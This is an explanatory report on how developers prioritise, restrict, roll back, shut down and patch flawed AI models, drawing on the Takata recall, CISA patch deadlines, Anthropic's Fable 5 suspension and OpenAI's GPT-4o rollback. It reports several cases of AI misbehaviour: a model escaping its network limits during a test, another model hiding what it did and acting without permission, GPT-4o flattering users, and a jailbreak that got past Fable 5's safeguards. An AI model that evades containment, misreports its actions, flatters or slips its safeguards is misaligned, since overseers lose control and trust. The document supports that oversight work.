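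Ridella said in *Coordinated Remedy Program Proceeding* that an inflator was more likely to rupture in a crash if the car had spent eight or nine years in a hot, humid region such as Miami than if the car was three years old. He noted that the inflator's position, unlike the other factors he had discussed, affected the severity of the injury and not the chance of a rupture. The regulator therefore estimated both the probability and the severity of harm for each vehicle. Manufacturers used the factors to sort their recalled vehicles into four priority groups.

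The deadlines depended on the risk group. Manufacturers had to have enough replacement inflators for the highest-risk group by 31 March 2016, for the next group by 30 September and for the third by the end of the year. They had until the end of 2017 to install them in all three groups, and until the end of 2019 to provide a permanent remedy for the lowest-risk group. The regulator expected the work to finish about two years earlier this way than if it left the industry alone.

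The regulator greatly enlarged the recall in May 2016 and amended its order that December, a little over eight months after the first supply deadline. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT Accelerates Replacements of Takata Air Bag Inflators* (2016), the amended order set deadlines for making parts available and new deadlines for progress and completion. The department had counted 11 deaths by then. A later NHTSA order shows that the amendment also added seven manufacturers. Because the recall had grown, the new dates don't prove that companies had missed the old ones. Still, a deadline for obtaining parts is a weak test of success, since a manufacturer can meet it while most of the cars still have their old inflators.

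The grouping itself was sensible, because if dealers had served owners in the order they called, a new car in a cool state could have received a part that an old one in Miami needed far more. An AI developer could also assign its engineers' time by risk. For example, it might repair the dosage error first in programs that write children's prescriptions, where a wrong dose may do more damage.

### CISA's repair deadlines

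US federal agencies have similar deadlines for fixing software. Since 2021, CISA has kept a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The accompanying directive required agencies to repair listed flaws within set times and report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the directive did not penalise late agencies.

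On 10 June 2026 the agency replaced this approach with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warned that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. The directive has four yes-or-no criteria: the flaw is on the list, the system is reachable from a public network, an attacker can automate the attack, and a successful attack gives total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations, which reduce to the following:

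| Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 3 days | Any three criteria, or all four |
| 14 days | A listed flaw that meets at most one other criterion, or an unlisted flaw in an exposed system that is either automatable or gives total control |
| 60 days | An unlisted flaw that is only exposed or only automatable, or one that is automatable and gives total control but is not exposed |
| Next major upgrade | No criteria, or total control only |

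Agencies therefore never have more than 14 days to fix a listed flaw. They can still have just three days to fix an unlisted flaw if it meets the other three criteria, so a short deadline can apply before any attack occurs.

In some three-day cases, staff must also check whether an attacker has already broken in. This applies when a listed flaw gives total control and meets at least one of the other two criteria. According to Inside Privacy, the recommended sequence is to save the data in memory, which disappears when the computer is switched off, before installing the patch.

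The deadline can also change while staff are working. If an unlisted flaw meets the other three criteria, the agency can move the deadline from three days to 60 by taking the system off the internet. The flaw remains, but staff can deal with something more urgent.

Agencies had 180 days to begin meeting these deadlines, according to CyberScoop. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, gave cloud providers until 7 December 2026 to adopt matching rules. It is too early to say whether the shorter deadlines will speed up repairs.

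### The ordering rule

Neither the Takata groups nor CISA's deadlines depend much on how long each repair will take. CISA's analysts record how difficult a repair is, but by design the difficulty does not change the priority. That is reasonable for judging how serious a flaw is, but when one team has to make the repairs one after another, a slow repair delays all the later ones.

Suppose two AI systems have the same flaw. System A causes 2 harms a day and takes 5 days to repair. System B causes 1 harm a day and takes 1 day to repair. One team repairs them one at a time, and each system keeps causing harm until its repair is finished.

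Suppose system A causes 2 harms a day and takes 5 days to fix, while system B causes 1 harm a day and takes 1 day to fix. The team can fix only one at a time. If it fixes A first, A causes 10 harms over 5 days and B causes 6 over 6 days, for a total of 16. If it fixes B first, B causes 1 harm over 1 day and A causes 12 over 6 days, for a total of 13. The team does better to start with B, even though A causes twice as many harms per day.

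The general rule comes from comparing two neighbours in the queue. Call their harm rates h₁ and h₂ and their repair times p₁ and p₂, and let the team reach the pair at time t. The harm from the two systems is:

- with system 1 first, h₁(t + p₁) + h₂(t + p₁ + p₂)
- with system 2 first, h₂(t + p₂) + h₁(t + p₁ + p₂)

Subtracting one line from the other leaves h₂p₁ − h₁p₂. System 1 should go first if this is negative, meaning that h₁/p₁ is larger than h₂/p₂. Swapping the two doesn't affect any other system, because the pair takes the same total time either way. The team can therefore start from any order and keep swapping neighbours that are the wrong way round. Each swap reduces the total harm, and no swaps remain once the systems are in order of harm rate divided by repair time, highest first.

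Wayne E. Smith published this result, often called Smith's rule, in a 1956 paper on factory scheduling, *Various Optimizers for Single-Stage Production*. In the example, A's ratio is 2/5, or 0.4, and B's is 1.

Adding a third system shows more clearly how this rule differs from simpler ones. System C causes 6 harms a day and takes 10 days to repair, so its ratio is 0.6 and the best order is B, C, A. That order results in 99 harms. Repairing the most harmful systems first (C, A, B) results in 106, and doing the quickest repairs first (B, A, C) results in 109.

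The estimates do not have to be very accurate. B stays ahead of A unless A's repair takes less than 2 days or A causes more than 5 harms a day, so a team could be wrong by a factor of two about either and still choose the right order. The rule's assumptions that all harms are equal and all rates are steady matter more. With several teams working in parallel, the rule no longer guarantees the lowest total harm, but it is usually a good place to start.

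Shared components also change the calculation, because one repair may fix several systems. If A and B fail because of the same safety classifier, and the developer can correct it for both in 2 days, only 6 harms occur in total. The team should treat that repair as a single job with a harm rate of 3 a day. Its ratio is 1.5, so it ranks ahead of either separate repair.

### Suspending a system and preventing catastrophe

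Switching a system off is usually much faster than repairing it. If the team suspends A at once, A's harm rate and ratio both fall to zero. The total falls from 13 harms to 1, which B causes during its one-day repair. A team that had ranked the two by daily harm would have put A first and now has to put B first. If C is also in the queue, suspending C moves it from second place to last under Smith's rule, and A moves up. The team should sort the queue again after every suspension.

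Suspending a system can also cause harm. If the manual procedure that replaces A causes one harm every two days, A's rate becomes 0.5 a day and its ratio becomes 0.1. Repairing B and then A would then result in 4 harms, still far fewer than the 13 without a suspension. If the manual procedure caused more than 2 harms a day, it would be better to leave A running.

The rule works less well for rare disasters. Suppose system D has done no harm yet, but has a 1% chance each day of causing an accident that kills 100 people, and takes 10 days to repair. Its expected harm is 1 death a day and its ratio is 0.1, so it is repaired after A and B. It therefore runs for 16 days, with about a 15% chance of disaster. Repairing it first would reduce that chance to just under 10%, but A and B would cause 30 more harms.

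D should wait based on the arithmetic alone, but the 1% is probably a guess, since nobody has seen the accident happen. If the true figure were 10%, D would tie with B for first place. The team would notice a wrong estimate for A within days, as harms accumulated faster or slower than expected, and could correct the order, but the first evidence of a wrong estimate for D might be the accident. A large enough disaster could also end the repair work.

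The best answer is to suspend D immediately and let the rule order the remaining repairs. That mostly avoids having to choose between the people D might harm and the people A and B are harming now. Anthropic plans something similar for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids. It says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. CISA's decision tree only partly supports this approach. Irreversible harm to the public always produces a high combined rating, whatever the prevalence, but without active exploitation the outcome is never stronger than Attend.

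Such an override needs a narrow definition, agreed in advance. Almost anyone can imagine a catastrophe involving their own system, and if every owner can claim the exception, the repair order no longer has any effect. CISA's fairly concrete threshold for irreversible physical harm requires that multiple fatalities are likely, or that a system controlling physical equipment will probably be lost or destroyed.

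### Small and vulnerable groups

Counting users is the easiest way to rank systems, but the ranking can be badly wrong. Suppose A is the hospital letter program, which serves 200,000 patients. Pharmacists catch most of the wrong doses, so each patient has a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm on a given day. B is the compressed model on the charity's laptops, which serves 1,000 patients in clinics without a pharmacist, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance. As before, A causes 2 harms a day and B causes 1. Ranking by users puts A first, which leads to 16 harms instead of 13 and makes B's patients wait longer, even though each of them faces a hundred times the risk.

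CISA warns against the same mistake, saying prevalence is "more than simply counting devices". If a few devices directly provide an essential service, their importance matters more than their number. The Takata groups also reflected the danger to each car's occupants, so cars in Puerto Rico ranked high even though the island has a small share of the country's vehicles.

Smith's rule corrects the error in this case, but only because B is quick to repair. Suppose a volunteer has to drive to each clinic and the work takes 10 days. B's ratio falls to 0.1, and the rule puts the clinics last. Repairing the hospitals first then gives 25 harms in total, compared with 40 if the clinics are repaired first. Poor and remote places are often slow to reach, so a rule that minimises total harm will tend to leave them until last.

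Some people would accept those 15 extra harms to protect the patients at greatest risk, but there seem to be less harmful ways to protect them. On the first day, someone can call the clinics and tell staff to check every dose by hand, which reduces the harm without changing the order of repairs. The developer can also limit how long any group waits, or reserve one engineer for systems whose users face a risk above a set level. Researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted about flaw reports said that an assessment of severity must distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society as a whole. A triage list could likewise have one column for total harm and another for the risk to each person.

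Both columns require knowing how often the harm occurs. For the charity's system, a team should measure how often the compressed model gets a dose wrong and multiply that by the number of doses the clinics give. A team that estimated harm from complaints would put the charity's rate near zero and fix its system last, because hospitals have staff who report errors, while a patient at a rural clinic may never learn that a computer suggested the dose.

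## Restricting, rolling back or shutting down a hosted model

Repairing a flawed model can take weeks, and the model keeps making the same mistakes in the meantime. If it runs on servers its developer controls, the developer can limit the damage by restricting the model, restoring an older version or shutting the model down.

### The five types of restriction

O'Brien and colleagues propose a four-stage plan for hosted models and sort the possible restrictions into five types. The speeds below are rough estimates that assume the developer built the controls before needing them.

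| Restriction | What it stops | What it costs users | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| By user: block some people, or serve only an approved list | Misuse by people the developer can identify | Little, unless the developer blocks whole groups | Minutes for a known account |
| By rate of use: cap prompts, tool calls, users or applications | Harm that depends on volume, such as mass-produced disinformation | Little for a person typing questions, a lot for automated products | Minutes |
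| By capability: filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take in, turn off further training by customers | One dangerous ability or kind of output | Harmless requests that a filter blocks by mistake | Minutes for a setting, days or weeks for a new filter |
| By use case: ban high-stakes uses, or cut the model off from tools such as a web browser | Harm in one field, or harm from the model's actions | Products in that field, or products that need the tools | Minutes for tools, much longer for a ban that customers have to obey |
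| Shutdown | All further harm from the copies the developer controls | Every product that depends on the model | Hours |

In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, which makes it practical for the first time to run the model as an unattended agent. Journalists then discover that people are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. This makes the agents impractical again but lets people keep using the model in other ways. The company can lift the limit only after several months, once the culprits have been found and other protections are in place.

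In the second scenario, attackers use a leaked model from another company to write prompts that get past a developer's filters faster than its staff can fix the filters. The developer considers keeping its approved customers online, but decides that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it shuts the model down for everyone.

A shutdown can take several forms. The developer may stop offering the model, and perhaps its predecessors too. It may cut power to the machines or delete the model permanently. It may also promise not to bring the model back until independent reviewers approve.

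Blocking individual users would do nothing to fix the dosage error, because no user is doing anything wrong. A cap on prompts would reduce wrong doses only by reducing the number of letters. A filter for implausible doses would help most, and until it is ready the developer could ban the use of the model for writing doses. The ban would work only if the developer knew which customers write medical letters and those customers passed the ban on.

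Developers can set some restrictions to start automatically, which makes sense when a failure spreads before staff can meet. If the threshold is too low, a false alarm can cut off everyone's access to a working model. O'Brien and colleagues also point to Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any production-line worker stop the line. Amazon similarly lets customer-support agents pull a product after reports of defects.

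### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all their users. It had released both on 9 June. They are the same model underneath, but Fable 5, the public version, has stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer most questions about cybersecurity, chemistry and biology in Fable 5's place. Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5% of sessions.

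At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes his instruction to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had ordered a restriction on certain users, not a general shutdown. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

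Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to customers, explains that people reach a model through internal tools, automated agents and other companies' products as well as by logging in. Checking passports at login would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic might know that an American software firm was sending it requests without knowing that a Canadian had typed them.

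The shutdown took hours. Pulsetic's copy of the public status notice, *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026), gives a start time of 12:50 a.m. on 13 June. If that is Coordinated Universal Time, the notice went up about three and a half hours after the letter arrived. Pulsetic lists the incident as "minor", so a customer whose alarms respond only to major outages could have missed the loss of both models.

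The effect depended on how people used the models. According to jc-aiwiki (2026), a personal wiki that relays posts from Anthropic's developer account, sessions already running on Fable 5 stopped with an error. New sessions opened with the user's chosen default model or Opus 4.8, and programs that requested Fable 5 by name got errors. Claude Marketplaces also reports what happened to new sessions and program requests, and its account matches. Someone who opened the app on Saturday morning could therefore continue with a weaker assistant, but a product with Fable 5 written into its code failed until someone changed the code or the product switched models automatically. According to the wiki, Anthropic also reset the usage limits of affected customers.

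Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, when the government approved access for a set of US organisations on 26 June. It was presumably first because the government could approve its few users by name. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of its national-security concerns. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer because Anthropic still had to re-enable access on each platform.

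### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

The order followed the Amazon researchers' report of a jailbreak, which they had used to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack.

Lutnick's letter expressed a broader fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter. Bloomberg also saw a copy and reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, though he cited laws about technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. He apparently presented no evidence of the risk.

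*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) also quotes a senior official as saying that Anthropic's response to the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. The wiki cites Politico's report that officials, including the treasury secretary, had first urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and made no commitment. The wiki also cites Wired's report that the National Security Agency believed someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards.

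If the agency was right, the government's case is stronger than the Amazon demonstration suggests. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The public version differs only in its safeguards. An official who thought those safeguards could be removed had a reason to act before anyone did serious damage, especially after the company declined to pause.

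Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and that the vulnerabilities were minor, already known, and ones other public models could also find. It said it had received only verbal evidence from the government. It also said that its own staff, outside organisations, and the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release.

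The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It warned that applying the standard behind this order to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. Some export-control lawyers doubted that the law covered the case, because customers use a hosted model remotely and nobody exports it.

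The two sides disagree mainly about what a narrow bypass implies. Anthropic concedes that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find a universal one eventually. It concludes that developers should layer protections, make attacks harder, and watch for the ones that succeed. An official could see the same concession as a reason not to sell such a model to the public. Anthropic says that government researchers later tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That supports Anthropic's position, although this account of the tests comes from Anthropic itself.

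The Straits Times reports that earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for surveillance inside the United States or for weapons that operate without human control. The government retaliated by putting the company on a national-security blacklist. Some commentators suspected that this dispute influenced the order, but the available evidence is inconclusive.

### The new classifier and its false alarms

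To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that targets the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) attributes that figure to tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Anthropic credits the centre only with the general judgement that the safeguards are strong. The figure covers only one technique, and an attacker who knows it no longer works will try another.

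The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Some of this is deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but slightly resemble dangerous ones. It calls this a safety margin. An attacker whose bypass only slightly succeeds then gets answers only to requests within the margin, which are of little use. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass was of this kind. It had already made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model, and many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

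When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can block far more legitimate requests than attacks. Suppose 100 out of every million programming requests come from attackers, and a classifier catches 99 of them. If it blocks 1% of the legitimate requests, it stops about 10,000 of them, or roughly 100 for each attack it catches. Anthropic hasn't said how much the new classifier raised the actual false-alarm rate.

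When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. This makes a cautious filter easier to tolerate. But a company that tested its product on Fable 5 in early June may now get more of its answers from Opus 4.8, and should test the product again.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

Restoring a previous version is easier when the developer has just replaced it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what went wrong.

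The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and monitored its use over the next two days. By Sunday, staff had concluded from users' reactions and their own monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. This quickly removed much of the problem because it did not require changing the model itself. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

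OpenAI's automated tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. Part of the cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

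Asking users whether they like the answers is a poor way to detect flattery, since people often enjoy it. It would probably miss the dosage error too, because a doctor may be pleased with a clear letter and not notice the wrong unit. Staff deciding whether to roll back should therefore test both the current and old versions for the specific flaw.

The rollback also caused users little disruption because they returned to a model they had been using a few days earlier. If a developer discovers a flaw after a year, customers may by then have built products that do not work on the older version.

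### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI restricted its own use of its most capable models. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports that one model, which was not supposed to have internet access, exploited a flaw in network settings during a test and obtained answers from an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) dates the incident to 20 September. OpenAI stopped the affected training run and then paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for those models. Inference means running a trained model to get answers.

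This was mainly a restriction by use case. A model without tools can still write text, but it cannot browse the web, run a program or send a message, so it can do much less with a hole in the network settings. The drawback is that most training and testing of agents has to stop, because developers do that work by letting agents use tools. Newspapers mostly described the measure as a pause in training.

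OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had fixed the problem. Setting a condition instead of a date is sensible when nobody knows how long a repair will take, but the company would judge for itself whether it had met the condition. In the strictest version of a pause listed by O'Brien and colleagues, independent reviewers make that judgement, because they have less to gain from an early restart.

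The Korea Times also reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not always honest about its actions and sometimes acted without permission. Cancelling a release is much easier than shutting down a model in service, because no customer depends on an unreleased model.

### Planning a fallback

Customers who depend on a model need a plan for when it becomes unavailable. O'Brien and colleagues want them to agree with the developer on a fallback, which may be an earlier model, software without AI, or human staff. A fallback matters most where an interruption could hurt people.

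A substitute model should not have the flaw that caused the shutdown. An older version from the same developer is the easiest to install but may well have the same flaw. A model from another developer is less likely to have it but may need new instructions and more testing. Using a separate supplier also helps when the original developer is in difficulty. Alex Szabo, the founder of TeakCharge, told McCann that customers should now "plan a second model into the contract", since a government can switch off the first.

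The substitute model can also fail. On 17 June, five days into the suspension, Opus 4.8 had three periods of elevated errors. The first lasted 42 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). Anthropic resolved the second about an hour and 40 minutes after announcing it, and its notice for the third covers just under an hour. The errors may have been unrelated to the suspension, because Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records a similar problem on 6 June, before Fable 5 was released. A hospital whose only fallback was Opus 4.8 would still have had to manage without either model for a while.

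Before an emergency, the software firm behind the letter program should test its substitute on old letters whose correct doses it knows. If the substitute makes no dosing errors in 500 letters, a common statistical rule (3 divided by the number of trials) puts the upper limit on its error rate at 0.6%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a hospital that sends 120 letters a day would still have about five with dosing errors each week, so pharmacists should keep checking the letters. The firm should give hospitals the test results, including the kinds of letter that the substitute handles badly.

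Greenberg Traurig advises customers to find every product and automatic route that could call the suspended model, including routes through other suppliers. It also advises them to check whether a substitute is compatible with what they have promised their own customers, their rules on handling data and any regulations in their industry, and to record when they lost access and which model they used instead. These checks are slow, so a hospital that starts them on the evening of a shutdown will probably have to write letters by hand for some time.

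Working without the program takes more staff time. Suppose a doctor needs 5 minutes to check a drafted letter and 20 minutes to write one. Writing 120 letters a day would then take an extra 30 hours of doctors' time, which few hospitals can spare. If only 40 of the patients have had their medicines changed, doctors could write full letters for them and use a five-minute standard form for the others, which would take an extra 10 hours. The hospital should decide in advance which patients need full letters. Staff should also practise working without the program occasionally, because those who have relied on it for years may have forgotten how.

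Some customers cannot safely lose a model without warning. The developer can put them on an approved list that keeps their access. This works well when the danger is misuse, since a hospital is unlikely to use the model to design a pathogen, but not for the dosage error, because hospitals are where that flaw causes harm. In that case, the developer could keep the model running for hospitals for a few days with doses blocked, while doctors add the doses by hand and the software firm installs the substitute.

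The developer has to know who these customers are and call them first. Its contracts should also suspend its uptime guarantees during an emergency, so that penalties do not push it to restore a dangerous model too early. An order like Lutnick's allows less room for this because it takes effect at once. A government that wanted to protect hospitals could name them in the order and give them a few days to switch.

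For some decisions, no fallback is good enough. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of launching a nuclear weapon, where they think it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start than to rely on a backup. The same may be true of a hospital ward that could not treat its patients safely for even an hour without a model.

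## Patching and retraining many models

A restriction or rollback limits the damage from a flaw but does not repair the model. A repair may take minutes if a new line of instructions is enough, or months if the developer has to train a new model. The table lists the main options, roughly from quickest to slowest.

| Repair | What changes | How it reaches the affected systems | How to undo it | What it cannot fix |
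|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Text the model receives before each request | An edit on the server, or a notice to each deployer | Restore the old text | Mistakes the model makes even when told not to |
| Updated safety classifier | The separate model that checks requests or outputs | Replacement on the server, or a new file for each deployer | Reload the old classifier | Harmful outputs that look normal |
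| Learned prefix | Numbers placed in front of every input | A file of a few megabytes for each model | Stop adding the prefix | Missing knowledge |
| Weight adapter | A small addition to the model's weights | One small file for a whole family of models | Unload it | Abilities that a derivative has lost |
| Further training | Many or all of the weights | A new model file, often many gigabytes | Reload the old weights | Derivatives that people have already made |
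| Training from clean data | The whole model | A new model | Return to the old model, if that is safe and legal | Old copies still in use |

### Changed instructions

OpenAI's first repair to the sycophantic GPT-4o was an edit to its system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison published the text from before and after the edit in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The earlier version told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. But part of the cause was the model's training, which a prompt cannot change. After the rollback, OpenAI announced changes to both the training and the prompts in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

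A developer's edit covers only its own products, because companies that build on a model usually write their own instructions. The developer would have to ask each of them to add the correction. The software firm behind the hospital letters could tell the model to copy every dose and unit exactly as it appears in the patient's record. This would help if the model can tell micrograms from milligrams but sometimes copies the wrong unit, and would do little if it cannot reliably tell them apart.

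*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a short instruction works as a repair. The researchers gave three models prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and generated 25 replies to each. Without any repair, 97% to 99% of the prompts produced at least one toxic reply. Adding "Generate safe responses" reduced this to between 83% and 90%. In a separate test with harmful requests, a simple instruction only modestly reduced harmful answers from models trained to follow instructions.

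### Updated safety classifiers

One classifier can protect every product that reaches a model through the developer's servers, as Fable 5's new one does. People who run a downloaded model have to install and run the classifier themselves. Reuel and colleagues note that methods for detecting attacks can be unreliable and can noticeably delay answers. Many protections also work well only inside a particular application, which has information the developer lacks. For example, a dose filter that does not know the drug and the patient will miss many errors, because fifty milligrams is a normal dose of one drug and a lethal dose of another.

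A stricter classifier usually blocks more legitimate requests as well. Suppose a public chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 200 are attempts at misuse. The old classifier catches 90% of the misuse and blocks 0.2% of legitimate requests, while the updated one catches 98% and blocks 0.5%.

| Per million requests | Old classifier | Update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse caught | 180 | 196 | +16 |
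| Misuse missed | 20 | 4 | −16 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | about 2,000 | about 5,000 | about +3,000 |

The update cuts the number of undetected misuse attempts by four fifths, but it wrongly blocks about 190 legitimate requests for each additional attempt it catches. If each wrongly blocked user loses five minutes, that adds up to about 16 hours per additional attempt caught. Most people would accept that much lost time to stop someone designing a pathogen, but few would to stop someone writing an insulting poem.

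The same update can be a poor choice for another product. If only 2 in a million requests to the hospital letter program are misuse, then in about every six million requests the update catches one more attempt and blocks about 19,000 legitimate requests. The number blocked could be higher, since medical letters mention drugs and poisons more often than ordinary conversation. The developer could keep the old setting for the hospitals, whose staff it can identify, and use the new one for the public.

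It could also send the additional blocked requests to a slower, more careful check. If that check releases 90% of the 3,000 legitimate requests and 2 of the 16 attempts at misuse, the update catches 14 more attempts than before and blocks only 300 more legitimate requests, or about 21 for each additional attempt caught.

### Safety policy patching

A learned prefix works somewhat like an instruction, but it consists of numbers set by training. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. Safety policy patching, a method from Arif and colleagues, puts 50 artificial tokens in front of every input. Their numbers need not correspond to any real words, so training can adjust them freely until the model behaves better, without changing the model's own weights.

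In Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters, each token is a list of 4,096 numbers. A fifty-token prefix therefore adds about 205,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's parameter count. The prefix file is 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the whole model. Over a one-megabit-per-second connection, the charity's clinics could download the prefix in about 40 seconds, while a new model would take about 29 hours.

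The training needs a reference model that already behaves more safely. It has two stages:

1. The reference model answers a set of prompts. The training program adjusts the prefix so that the flawed model becomes more likely to produce the same answers.
2. The program then learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, a safe one from the reference model and an unsafe one from the flawed model. It adjusts the prefix to make the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one.

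The second stage uses a method called direct preference optimisation. Let p be the probability that the flawed model gives an answer without the prefix, and p⁺ the probability with it. For each pair, the program computes

r = log(p⁺ of safe answer / p of safe answer) − log(p⁺ of unsafe answer / p of unsafe answer)

and minimises the loss −log σ(0.1 × r), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A prefix that changes neither probability has a loss of 0.693. One that doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one has a loss of 0.626, so the program moves in that direction.

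The researchers discarded pairs in which the two answers were about equally toxic, and pairs in which even the better answer was too toxic. Without the second filter, the model could have learned to prefer the milder of two bad answers. Both stages were necessary, because the first alone hardly made the model safer, and the second alone reduced toxicity but left the model writing poor text.

The results for toxicity were good. These are the shares of test prompts that produced at least one toxic reply in 25:

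| Model | Unrepaired | With prefix | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

Two of the repaired models did better than their references, perhaps because the second stage used only the least toxic of the reference's 25 answers to each prompt. The prefixes also worked on a different set of prompts. In tests with harmful requests, the repaired models complied about as rarely as the reference models. The repairs made the text somewhat less fluent, most clearly in Llama-3-8B. Scores on a general knowledge test changed little.

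LoRA, a more common way to repair a model with little compute, trains a small set of extra weights inside the model. On Llama-2-7B, a LoRA adapter with 40 million parameters reduced toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix. The adapter slowed the model's answers by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the prefix, but an operator can avoid most of that delay by merging the adapter into the model's weights.

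Prefixes combine badly, which matters if a recall involves several flaws. The researchers trained one prefix against toxicity and another against gender bias. Averaging the two made the model give toxic replies to every test prompt, and training the second on top of the first left 83% of prompts with a toxic reply. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes joining prefixes as a workable way to cover several risks. The best method, continuing to train the toxicity prefix on examples of both problems, reduced the share of sentences with gendered words from 66% to 3%, but the toxic share rose from 43% to 58%. Even the 43% is much higher than the 12.5% measured for Llama-2-7B in the main experiment, so the size of the benefit seems to depend on how each prefix is trained and tested.

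All the models in the study date from 2023 or 2024, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. The method may work less well on the much larger models released since then that reason at length and use tools. It also requires a reference model without the flaw, because training on text from a model with the same dosage error would reproduce the error. The reference can be another company's hosted model, since the training needs only its text. Each model needs its own prefix, and customers who can send only text to a hosted model have to wait for the developer to install the prefix.

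### One adapter for many derivatives

The Safety Direction Adapter takes less work per model, because one file serves every derivative of the same base model. Han and Takahashi designed it for organisations that download a derivative without knowing exactly how its maker trained it. They start from the version of the base model that its developer trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They give it harmful and harmless prompts and record the numbers inside the model as it finishes reading each one. The average difference between the two sets of numbers is a "safety direction", a pattern that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

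The adapter changes a derivative's weights so that this pattern has more influence on its output. In the small models, it strengthens the pattern by 20% in each layer. Finding the directions takes a minute or two on a single older graphics processor, and an operator can then load the same adapter file into any derivative with the same structure. No training is needed, and the operator can unload the file if it causes problems.

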